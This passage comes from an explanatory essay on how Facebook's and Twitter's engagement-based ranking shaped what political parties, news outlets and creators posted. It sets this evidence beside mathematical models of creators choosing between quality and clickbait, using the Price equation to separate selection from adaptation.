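This doesn't disprove the claim about 80% negative posts, since a smaller party may have made it. Civic Platform's team wouldn't say whether the claim matched feedback from anyone in the party, and Law and Justice declined interviews. Batorski also looked only at official pages, while much of the fighting took place elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's campaigns attacked what they called LGBT "ideology", but not on the party's main account. Still, the 80% figure is one anonymous team's estimate of its own behaviour, so it is poor evidence about Polish politics as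 a whole.

Razem, a small left-wing party, described the pressure but did not say it had given in completely. Anna Sikora, who ran its social media, told the Post that "Facebook wants blood". Posts quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached many people, while other posts mostly reached existing supporters. Razem tried short videos and sharing in groups instead, with limited success.

Facebook replied that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions". Its spokespeople said that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that if Facebook were the main cause, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook was popular. In a statement to Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), the company added that interacting with friends and family was better for people than the alternative.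 These are reasonable objections to blaming Facebook for polarization in general, but they don't address the narrower complaint, which Facebook's own researchers had taken seriously, that parties got more reach by attacking each other.

American evidence suggests that whether negative posts get more engagement depends on what one measures. Kim (2026), in *Negativity vs. Incivility*, studied 1,493 partisan Facebook pages over 13 years. Negative posts got more angry reactions but fewer likes and shares. Uncivil posts more consistently got more engagement of several kinds. *Negative sentiment and congressional cuetaking on social media*, however, found that negative posts by politicians got more likes, comments and shares. The results may differ because politicians attract different audiences from partisan pages, or because the studies classified posts differently. The rule that negative posts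 do better is therefore too simple, and a party that followed it could easily have copied the wrong feature of its rivals' posts.

### Separating selection from adaptation

An earlier set of Facebook changes, aimed partly at clickbait, had affected publishers in two ways. According to Digiday, the changes effectively destroyed ViralNova's business model. At LittleThings, two employees stayed up all night rewriting the headlines of every story scheduled for the next day. Both outcomes would have reduced clickbait in the feed, the first through selection among creators and the second through adaptation.

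The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, divides a change in an average into two parts. *Price's equation made clear* describes the first, selection, as the change that comes from some things becoming more or less common. The second, which biologists call transmission, covers all other change and here corresponds to adaptation. The equation also applies beyond living things, and *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes that economists have used it to study firms.

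Suppose two parties have equal reach, and 50% of the first party's posts and 80% of the second's are negative. The average weighted by reach is 65%. Then the ranking changes, the first party moves to 60% negative, and reach shifts to 40% for the first party and 60% for the second. The new average is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 80% = 72%, up 7 percentage points.

*Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* gives the equation in this form, with z for the trait, which here is the percentage of a party's posts that are negative:

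change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

Here w is a party's new share of reach divided by its old share, so it is 40/50 = 0.8 for the first party and 60/50 = 1.2 for the second. Δz is the change in each party's own percentage, 10 for the first party and 0 for the second. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the parties that gain reach are the more negative ones.

1. Selection is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. This gives (0.8 × 50 + 1.2 × 80) / 2 − 1 × 65 = 68 − 65 = 3 points. If neither party had changed its posts, the shift in reach alone would have raised the average to 68%.
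2. Adaptation is (0.8 × 10 + 1.2 × 0) / 2 = 4 points. The first party became 10 points more negative, and it now has 40% of the reach.

There is more than one way to split the total between selection and adaptation. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses another standard form, in which the covariance uses each party's new percentage and the second part is the plain average of the changes. In the example, this form gives 2 points to selection and 5 to adaptation. The two forms differ by a point because the party that changed its posts also lost reach, and its change counts for less at 40% of the reach than at 50%. The earlier two-by-two calculation had a similar problem because the blame depended on which side changed first.

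Neither form identifies causes. The ranking change could account for all 7 points, but an election campaign could have produced the same figures without it.

The calculation also treats everything a party posts as equally visible. If half of a party's posts are negative but Facebook mostly shows people that half, the party will seem more negative to its followers even though it hasn't changed what it posts. Batorski's finding about shares makes this plausible for Poland. Measuring this effect would require data on each post's reach, which Facebook doesn't publish.

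Psychologists and anthropologists face the same question about human culture. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* asks how important selection is if most of culture's apparent design comes from the way people alter what they pass on. On Facebook, the answer would affect what happens if the company reverses a ranking change. The first party could return to 50% within a week, while the second would have no old habits to return to and might keep the followers it had gained.

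### A party that suited the ranking

Poland's far-right Confederation party resembles the second party in the example. Most Polish parties complained about Facebook's ranking, but Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran Confederation's social media, told the Post that "this algorithm is not the worst thing", though he also called it a "hate algorithm". He thought the party was good at emotional messages. Its posts against immigration, lockdowns and vaccines generally did well. By 2021 it had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament.

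The party seems not to have needed to change its style to do well, so its success looks more like selection than adaptation. But it was formed only in late 2018, after the ranking change, so it had no earlier style as a party to compare with. The simple version of Price's equation also doesn't account for newcomers. Someone applying it to Poland would need to add a separate term for them or treat the groups that formed the coalition as its earlier form.

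Grabarczyk credited Facebook with about 70% of Confederation's success in the 2019 election, when the party won 7% of the vote. He had a reason to rate his own work highly. The party also had unusually young and enthusiastic supporters, who might have made it popular on Facebook under the old ranking too. One analysis found that the 14 most popular posts by Polish parties in a single week all came from Confederation. Facebook objected that reactions and comments don't measure how many people saw a post.

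### Local parties in the United States

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, looked for a similar advantage across more than a thousand local American parties. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared the parties' posts between January and June of each year:

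| Shares, January to June | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Democratic parties | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Local Republican parties | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

Democratic shares rose to 3.6 times their earlier level and Republican shares to 11 times, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. A statistical model estimated that the change happened in the autumn of 2018. Nothing similar happened on Twitter, which makes a general rise in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation for the jump.

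Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the idea that its ranking had done this "implausible", according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). It said that the 2018 change had reduced public content, including posts by parties, and that the trends coincided with a divisive election cycle. The first point has some merit, because shares rose for both parties when a reduction in public content would be expected to lower them. The jump also came months after Facebook announced the change. Reuning acknowledged that nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

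Even if the ranking change caused the jump, the share counts don't show whether it came from selection or adaptation. Republican parties may have kept posting the same things and had them shared more, or they may have learned to write posts that scored higher under the new ranking.

### News outlets

A year after the change, the analytics firm NewsWhip reported that stories about abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook, and that "angry" was the top reaction to political content. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019) warned that these stories might have risen anyway. The most shared story of early 2019 was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might have been in Waco, Texas. Its headline included the phrase "in our area", so many people elsewhere probably thought it was about their own town, and they would have shared it under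 almost any ranking.

Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe (2021), in *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*, tracked more than two million posts by 32 Australian news outlets between 2014 and 2020. They found that most outlets had been losing engagement since 2016, with no sudden collapse in reactions or comments in early 2018. The worst losses were at "social news" sites, such as BuzzFeed's Australian edition, which had built their audiences on Facebook. Their score for reactions, set to 1 at the early 2017 level, fell from 3.9 in January 2016 to 0.18 in November 2020.

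Australia's two public broadcasters gained reactions, comments and shares after the change. Bailo and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have favoured them because Australians trust them. The broadcasters' articles were also free to read, and people of every political persuasion commented on them. The study didn't measure how angry the comments were, but the result suggests that an outlet could do well under the new ranking without turning to partisan attacks.

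The outlets responded differently. Melbourne's *Herald Sun* posted less in 2018 and more in 2019, while the *Guardian* changed little. Some outlets seem to have been trying to work out the new ranking, and others seem to have been leaving Facebook. In *Facebook Friends?*, Gruen and Townes likewise found that nonprofit American news sites generally lost traffic from Facebook, but by varying amounts.

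In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) studied what creators posted. They asked over 1,100 American users which pages and groups they followed, then collected posts dating back to 2012 from a sample of these. They modeled the trend before January 2018 to predict what would have happened without the ranking change. In the first year after the change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than predicted, though the number of political posts had barely changed.

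That percentage is relative. If 18 posts in every 100 would otherwise have been political, the share rose to about 21%, and about 13 of the other 82 posts disappeared. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts with little engagement. But they counted every post that pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so filtering couldn't have changed the count. Their result would have to mean that pages and groups published fewer non-political posts, perhaps because fewer people were seeing them. Some pages may have stopped posting, while others dropped their lighter material. The midterm elections that year could also have affected the political share.

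This would make feeds more political even if nobody wrote more political posts. Peretti's email describes the same pressure from inside a company that was struggling to find readers for its articles on animals and self-care.

### Angry reactions and later changes

In 2018, Facebook reduced the weight of an emoji reaction from five likes to four. The next year, its researchers found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts, and that politicians were "weaponizing" them. Staff proposed giving the angry reaction a lower weight than the others, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. Part of the trouble was that an angry reaction can mean several things. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click it to show they disliked something, although this made Facebook show them more similar posts.

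In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to one and a half likes. That September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that Facebook did not have to give up activity to reduce such content.

The cut wouldn't have helped the restored bicycle much. With the new reaction weights and the old weights for everything else, it scores 173 points, and the accusation against the mayor still scores 500, because most of the accusation's points came from comments. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. This may be why Grabarczyk told the Post in 2021 that Confederation hadn't noticed much difference.

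Zuckerberg was more reluctant to change how Facebook treated comments and reshares. In spring 2020 the company stopped giving health and civic posts extra credit for responses further down a chain of reshares, after tests showed this reduced false content. When staff proposed doing the same for other subjects, Zuckerberg said Facebook wouldn't do it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [meaningful social interactions] impact". In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

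By then Facebook was also starting to show people less news. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) followed 40 American news outlets and found that reactions to their posts fell by about 78% over those years. Reactions rose on 21 pages belonging to shops, sports leagues and other non-news organizations. The news outlets kept posting at about the same rate, so the fall didn't come from their posting less.

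In January 2025 Meta ended the policy, and average reactions to news posts nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Talaga and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to Facebook's new approach or to the eventful start of Donald Trump's second presidency.

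## A mathematical model of creators choosing between quality and clickbait

Elections and news events changed what people posted on Facebook at the same time as the ranking did, so nobody could isolate the effect of the ranking. In a mathematical model, the modeller can change the ranking rule and keep everything else fixed. The model can therefore show what a ranking rule gives creators an incentive to do, but it can't show what happened on any real platform, because its creators and viewers are invented.

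*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a contest in which creators can raise engagement by making better content or by adding tricks that viewers dislike.

### The rules of the contest

Two numbers describe each piece of content. Quality, q, is expensive to produce and viewers like it. Gaming, g, is cheap and viewers dislike it. In the paper's main example, which is loosely based on Twitter, three formulas do the rest:

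cost to the creator = q + γg

engagement score = q + g

benefit to the viewer = q − g/t + α

The number γ is the effort needed for a unit of gaming. It lies between 0 and 1, so gaming always takes less effort than quality to raise the score by the same amount. The number t is the viewer's tolerance for gaming. The number α is the value a viewer gets from content made with no effort, compared with doing something else. The score treats q and g alike because Twitter counted all retweets the same, whether people were sharing careful work or adding a furious comment to something offensive.

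The contest has four stages:

1. The creators all choose their q and g at the same time and pay the cost.
2. A viewer arrives.
3. The platform, which knows the viewer's tolerance, rules out anything with a benefit below zero and recommends whichever remaining item has the highest engagement score.
4. The viewer watches if the benefit is at least zero.

The creator whose item the platform recommends earns 1. The others earn nothing and have still paid their costs.

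### Two creators in numbers

Suppose there are two creators, t is 1, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. A woodworker makes a video with a quality of 0.4 and no gaming. It costs 0.4 to make, scores 0.4 and gives the viewer a benefit of 0.9. A rival can outscore it with a video that has no quality and 0.45 of gaming. That video costs 0.045 to make and scores 0.45. Its benefit to the viewer is only 0.05, but that is above zero, so the viewer watches it.

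The woodworker can respond by adding gaming to the good video. Viewers will accept up to 0.9 of it, because 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0. Adding that much raises the cost only from 0.4 to 0.49, but it raises the score from 0.4 to 1.3. The rival can't match that score with gaming alone, because viewers refuse a video with no quality once its gaming passes 0.5.

This is why both creators add gaming up to the limit of what viewers will tolerate. A creator spends 0.9 to reach an engagement score of 0.9 through quality alone, but only 0.27 to reach it with 0.2 of quality and 0.7 of gaming. At the limit, a creator must add quality before adding more gaming. Another 0.1 of quality makes room for another 0.1 of gaming, so the creator spends 0.11 to gain 0.2 of engagement.

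No fixed pair of videos is stable. If both creators make the same video, either could win every time by slightly outdoing the other. If they kept outdoing each other, costs would climb to 1, the value of winning. One creator would then give up, the other would go back to making a video that costs little, and the climb would start again.

The equilibrium is therefore a set of odds. Each creator picks at random from a range of videos, with odds that leave neither able to do better by choosing differently. Here that means each video's chance of winning equals its cost, so creators only break even on average:

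| Quality | Gaming | Engagement score | Cost | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 0.86 | 1.36 | 2.23 | 1.00 | 100% |

Every video in the table gives the viewer a benefit of zero. Only the 5% of videos with no quality and less than 0.5 of gaming give more.

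### Quality and gaming rise together

The table shows the first result, that better videos contain more gaming, because viewers will put up with more of it when a video is better. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any group of viewers with the same tolerance, as long as gaming takes some effort or money. In this model clickbait accompanies good work, though people usually picture it as what creators make instead.

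To check this against real posts, they used a survey by Milli and colleagues in which 1,730 people answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and in a chronological one. Readers had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4, and this rating stood for gaming. The number of likes stood for quality. The rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were mostly positive but weak:

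| Tweets | Personalized feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All but the last were statistically significant. This is weak support for the model, because likes are a kind of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would be positive even if people had put no work into their tweets. Many other emotions also correlated with likes, including pleasant ones that are not plausibly gaming. In the personalized feed, the correlation for all tweets is higher than for either kind separately, probably in part because political tweets are both angrier and more popular.

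### Making tricks more expensive

One might expect quality to improve if gaming became harder. In the model it gets worse. The paper's formulas give these averages for the two woodworkers:

| Cost of a unit of gaming | Quality of the video watched | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Winning is worth at most 1 in the model, which limits how much effort creators will put in. They need clickbait to keep up with each other, so when clickbait takes more effort, they have less left for quality.

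Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. But the last column of the table is a reason for caution. Videos are best when gaming takes no effort, but viewers don't benefit because the extra gaming cancels out the improvement. Viewers do very slightly better when gaming takes a lot of effort and the videos are poor.

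Viewers would be far better off if platforms ranked by quality. Creators would have no reason to add gaming, the average quality watched would again be 0.67, and viewers would lose none of that value to gaming, for a benefit of 1.17. But platforms usually can't observe quality. Satisfaction surveys like YouTube's are a rough substitute, and the paper suggests that even such noisy feedback may be worth using.

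### When ranking by engagement loses engagement

If the available content never changed, ranking by engagement would produce the most engagement by definition. Once creators respond to the ranking, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This result depends on viewers having different tolerances for clickbait.

Suppose gaming takes no effort and α is 1. Half the viewers tolerate almost no gaming, while the other half have a t of 0.5 and will watch a worthless video with up to 0.5 of gaming. A creator who adds enough gaming to win the tolerant viewers loses the rest, but one who adds none will usually lose the tolerant viewers to a rival who does. Each creator is mostly competing for half the audience, so putting much effort into quality isn't worthwhile. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant viewers, and the others find nothing they are willing to watch.

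Average engagement is 0.41 per viewer. Under quality ranking, it is 0.67, because one good video can win every viewer and creators therefore invest more. Immorlica and colleagues prove the result when there are many different audiences, and their simulations suggest that two are enough.

When all viewers are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. For the two woodworkers, it produces about 1.6, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. So the result is a warning about what can happen. An ordinary A/B test would not detect it because the test ends before creators respond.

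### Worse than random

Fourth, Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations are better for viewers than engagement ranking whenever viewers are alike and α is above zero. Suppose the platform recommends at random among the items that viewers would accept. Neither woodworker can improve their chances by adding quality or gaming, so both make videos with neither. Viewers then get the basic 0.5, compared with 0.0004 under engagement ranking.

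The result requires α to be positive, meaning that watching a video nobody worked on is still better than doing something else. That seems doubtful for a random upload to YouTube. If α is zero or less, viewers get nothing under either system. The viewers in this model also differ only in how much gaming they tolerate. They all want the same kind of video, so random recommendations can't send a lecture to someone who wanted a prank. The comparison therefore leaves out much of the purpose of real ranking systems, which is to find the right video for each person. In a version of the model with two kinds of viewers, either system can do better than the other.

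The example also shows how hard it is to assign blame. If the platform adopts engagement ranking and the woodworkers don't react, viewers still get 0.5. If the woodworkers game their videos and the platform then goes back to recommending at random, viewers get about 0.01. By the method of the earlier two-by-two table, the creators account for nearly all the loss and the ranking for none of it. Yet these creators would never have gamed their videos if the platform hadn't ranked by engagement.

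### What viewers know before they watch

Viewers in this model know exactly what they will get, and they refuse anything that would leave them worse off. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it excludes most of what we mean by an audience weakness. A viewer in the model might accept an irritating title because the video is worth it, which is a choice they could defend on reflection, but would not sit through eight minutes about an empty room.

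The results also depend on this assumption. If neither the viewers nor the platform could tell quality from gaming in advance, the woodworkers would stop investing in quality altogether, because gaming brings the same engagement at a tenth of the cost. The average viewer would then end up about 6 units worse off than if they had done something else. Quality and gaming rise together only because viewers can decline to watch. Real audiences are somewhere in between, since they are fooled for a while and then learn, as Upworthy's readers seem to have done.

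Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study a case closer to ordinary clickbait. Each creator chooses a click rate by writing a more or less exaggerated description, and the platform learns what the item is worth only after people click. The platform wants clicks, but it also wants the description to match the item. One of the paper's formulas for its interests, with the penalty for a mismatch set at 5, is:

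value to the platform = click rate × worth − 5 × (click rate − worth)²

For an item worth 0.8, the best click rate is 0.88, which gives the platform 0.67. If the creator exaggerates until everybody clicks, the platform gets 0.60. Recommending the best item doesn't prevent exaggeration, even if the platform knows every click rate and every item's worth. The creator of the best item can exaggerate until it is barely better than the next one and still be recommended every time.

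The paper proposes that the platform keep estimating each item's click rate and worth, and stop recommending a creator whose click rate is clearly out of line. In equilibrium, this threat keeps creators close to the click rate the platform wants. But the platform needs a trustworthy measure of an item's worth after the click. YouTube got a better measure when it moved from clicks to watch time, though watch time still counts hours people regret.

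### The impulsive self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model people who keep watching against their own wishes. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has finished it. Refilling would have been fine if the bowl had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take the chips away.

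Each person in the model has a considered self, whose wishes count as the person's real ones, and an impulsive self that acts faster. After each item, the impulsive self may want another, and if it does, the person watches the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the considered self chooses whether to stay. The chance that the impulsive self wants another is the content's moreishness. The chance that the considered self is still interested after an item is its span. If an hour's worth of other activities is the yardstick, so that the time spent on one item would otherwise be worth 1, then on average:

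items watched = 1/(1 − span) + moreishness/(1 − moreishness)

net benefit = (value of an item − 1)/(1 − span) − moreishness/(1 − moreishness)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the person is getting something out of the session. The second covers the time afterwards, when they are stuck. With invented values, including items worth 2 each while interest lasts, the results look like this:

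| Span | Moreishness | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but in one the person got a great deal out of ten items, and in the other they would have done just as well staying away. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish them. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow until the visit stops being worthwhile. Then the person quits "cold turkey" and engagement drops to zero. With everything else fixed, engagement peaks at the level of moreishness that leaves the person no better off for visiting.

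Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make users happy but mistakes long sessions for happy ones. Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit to users rise together up to a point.

This is a much better account of audience weakness, because people do watch things they don't want to. It still assumes that the considered self correctly predicts the downsides of a typical visit, so nobody loses out on average. That assumption fails for someone who opens the app each night expecting to stay ten minutes and stays for two hours. The model also leaves out any effect of past viewing on later cravings, as there might be with an addiction.

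That model has no creators either, and the platform chooses from the content that could exist. Immorlica and colleagues add creators by treating span as quality and moreishness as gaming, and their main results still hold. Competing creators then raise moreishness until opening the app is barely worthwhile for users, the same point the well-meaning platform reached by misreading its data.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models what a platform should recommend to people whose choices are partly driven by temptation. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the person gains from it, and a temptation value, which affects only whether they choose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a documentary has 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, a drama has 6 for both, and scrolling through another app has 1 and 7. Someone who gives enrichment a weight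 of 30% and temptation 70% when choosing scores them at 3.8, 6.0 and 5.2. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the person scrolls through the other app instead and gains 1. If it recommends the drama, they watch it and gain 6.

The paper therefore proposes choosing recommendations by the enrichment people will actually consume. For a student with an exam the next day, that could mean recommending nothing. The model's items are fixed, but if the documentary's maker could raise its temptation from 2 to just over 4, people would choose it over scrolling and gain 8. A hook that gets someone to watch a good film is not gaming, because it doesn't leave the viewer worse off.

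Without such a recommender, viewers have to steer the algorithm themselves. According to *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), people who impulsively linger on the wrong content can steer the algorithm away from it only if they deliberately engage with that content less often.

### Which audience to aim for

Creators also choose their subject and audience. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice using exposure games. Each creator picks a position in the space of tastes that the ranking system uses, and the system scores how well that position matches each viewer. A setting called temperature determines how strongly the system favours the best match. At a low temperature the best match gets nearly all the exposure, while a higher temperature spreads exposure around, as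 a platform might do to explore what people like.

Suppose half the viewers want comedy and half want history. A pure comedy video scores 1 with comedy viewers and 0 with history viewers, while a mixture scores about 0.71 with both. Three creators already make mixtures. At a temperature of 0.1, the algorithm mostly shows viewers the videos that match them best, so a fourth creator gets 43% of all exposure by making pure comedy and 25% by making another mixture. At a temperature of 2, every video gets shown a lot, so pure comedy gets 23% and the mixture still gets 25%. More exploration can therefore push creators away from unusual work that one group loves and towards videos that are acceptable to all viewers.

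*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) shows how production costs also affect whether creators split into genres. In one example, two viewers have entirely different tastes, and the cost of content is its overall magnitude raised to a power β. Content that scores 1 with one viewer costs 1. Content that scores 1 with both costs 2 if β is 2, the same as making a separate item for each viewer. If β is 4, it costs 4, twice as much as making separate items. Creators in this example specialize when β is greater than 2.

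Specialization also lets creators make a profit, because fewer of them compete in each genre. In the earlier example with tolerant and intolerant viewers, for instance, each creator expected a profit of 0.25, while the two woodworkers, who competed for identical viewers, broke even.

Even a longer A/B test would have trouble measuring how creators respond. Hron and colleagues point out that engineers can't easily assign creators to different versions of the ranking, since each creator's viewers would be spread across all of them. They propose simulating creators' responses before a change goes live. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) gives an example of what this can reveal. Ranking systems deliberately blur their estimates of each viewer's tastes to avoid overreacting to a few odd clicks. The paper finds that the best amount of blurring is lower once creators adapt, at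 least for viewers with popular tastes, presumably because creators aim at the platform's estimate of the audience and a blurred estimate gives them the wrong target.

### Whether creators ever settle down

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if creators reach it. Hron and colleagues prove that an exposure game may have no equilibrium in which each creator sticks to a single kind of content. If none exists, creators may keep changing their content forever. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) model creators who are rewarded for engagement as well as exposure, which leads each to concentrate on a single feature of viewers' tastes. In simulations using data on films, music and clothing rental, creators took turns making their best response to the others and almost always reached an equilibrium within relatively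 few steps. Higher temperatures made the content more alike, as in the comedy and history example, and left both creators and viewers worse off.

Those simulated creators could calculate their best response exactly, while real creators have to rely on a dashboard, a few noisy comparisons and a lot of luck. *PPA-Game* (2024) criticizes earlier models for largely overlooking how creators adjust, and *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) lists among its own limitations that its creators have perfect information and don't learn. It seems safest to treat an equilibrium as the direction in which a ranking rule pushes creators, since they may never reach it, particularly if the platform changes the rule every few months.

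### Changing what creators earn

Several papers propose changing creators' incentives directly. Under ordinary reward rules, popular subjects attract too many creators. If ten channels split 900 football fans equally, each gets 90 viewers, more than the 50 it would get as the only chess channel. So nobody serves the chess fans, even though the tenth football channel adds almost nothing for viewers. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* that a broad class of reward rules has this flaw, including the common ones that pay for exposure or engagement. The flaw arises because total pay in a subject never falls as its content gets better matched to viewers. The researchers suggest reducing the total once a subject becomes too crowded, so that some creators move elsewhere.

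Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, divide a fixed budget according to what the platform would lose if each creator left:

payment = budget × (value with the creator − value without) / value with the creator

Suppose the budget is 100 and the platform is worth 10 with two phone reviewers and a synthesizer restorer. Losing one reviewer would reduce that value by 1, because the other covers the same phones, while losing the restorer would reduce it by 3. Each reviewer therefore gets 10 and the restorer gets 30. If reviewing phones costs each reviewer 15, one of them leaves. The platform is now worth 9, and losing the remaining reviewer would reduce that by 6, so that reviewer's pay rises to 67 and the restorer's to 33. If restoring costs 20, neither remaining creator has a reason to leave, and the reviewer who left has no reason to return.

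The paper proves that this rule always has a stable outcome, and that creators will reach one if they keep making changes that benefit them, though this may take an extremely long time. When each creator's costs are small compared with the budget, the platform gets at least about half the value it could get if it knew every creator's costs. There may be no stable outcome if creators are instead paid by their Shapley value, the averaging method used earlier to share out blame, even though that sounds fairer.

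New creators must decide how hard to work before anyone has seen their videos. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, proposes guaranteeing them some early showings, publishing a pass mark, and paying a one-time bonus to those who reach it. The pass mark should be neither very easy nor very hard to reach, because at either extreme a somewhat better video barely changes the creator's chance of earning the bonus.

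These schemes depend on what the platform counts as value. Nguyen assumes that engagement reflects real quality and that creators can't manipulate it. If that assumption is wrong, a new creator could reach the pass mark with clickbait such as a collapsing table. The payment rule in *Compensation Design* has the same weakness if the platform measures its value in watch time.

A platform may also profit from recommending things people don't want. In Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, an advertising-funded platform rewards creators with exposure to encourage them to work harder, because better content brings in more viewers. The most profitable algorithm therefore shows some people videos that aren't worth their attention. It gives the least able creators no exposure and those just above the cutoff a substantial amount, a jump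 the paper calls an "attention cliff".

When the platform can also pay creators, under a mild condition it rewards the less able ones with exposure alone and the most able with both exposure and money. If advertising becomes more profitable, users' attention becomes more valuable to the platform, so it pays creators more and makes fewer irrelevant recommendations. The unwanted recommendations in this model are entirely the platform's choice, not the result of anyone gaming the system.

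Changing how platforms pay creators may have limited effect in practice, because platforms provide only a minority of creators' income. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast that American social media creators would get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content and 24.4% from platform payouts. Sponsors pay for reach, so a creator who gave up clickbait in response to a new payment rule could lose more money from sponsors than they gained from the platform.

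## Experiments that separate the feed from the creators

A standard feed experiment gives a random group of users a different ranking while creators keep posting for the old one. Both groups of users draw on the same supply of posts, so any difference between them shows the effect of ranking existing content differently. The experiment doesn't show what creators would make if everyone had the new ranking.

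Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested the effect of a post's position separately from its content. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts, with the same posts in a different order for different people, and asked them to pick one to three posts out of ten that they wanted to read more about. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. Few participants said that position had influenced them, and it made no clear difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. So ranking can give one creator much more attention than another without viewers thinking any better of the work.

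### What Twitter's ranking chose

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement ranking for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, then asked the user about all of the tweets in random order. Users could take part up to four times, which presumably explains why Immorlica and colleagues counted 1,730 responses in the same survey.

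The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Difference in SD | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked political tweets were also more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 standard deviations), and people felt worse about their opponents after reading them. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking. Yet when asked, people barely preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. This is fairly direct evidence of an audience weakness, though quick survey answers are only a rough guide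 to what people would want on reflection.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. From roughly twenty tweets per person, they kept the ten that the person rated highest. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as under engagement ranking. People therefore say they want some of the hostility that engagement ranking promotes, so audience weakness doesn't explain all of it.

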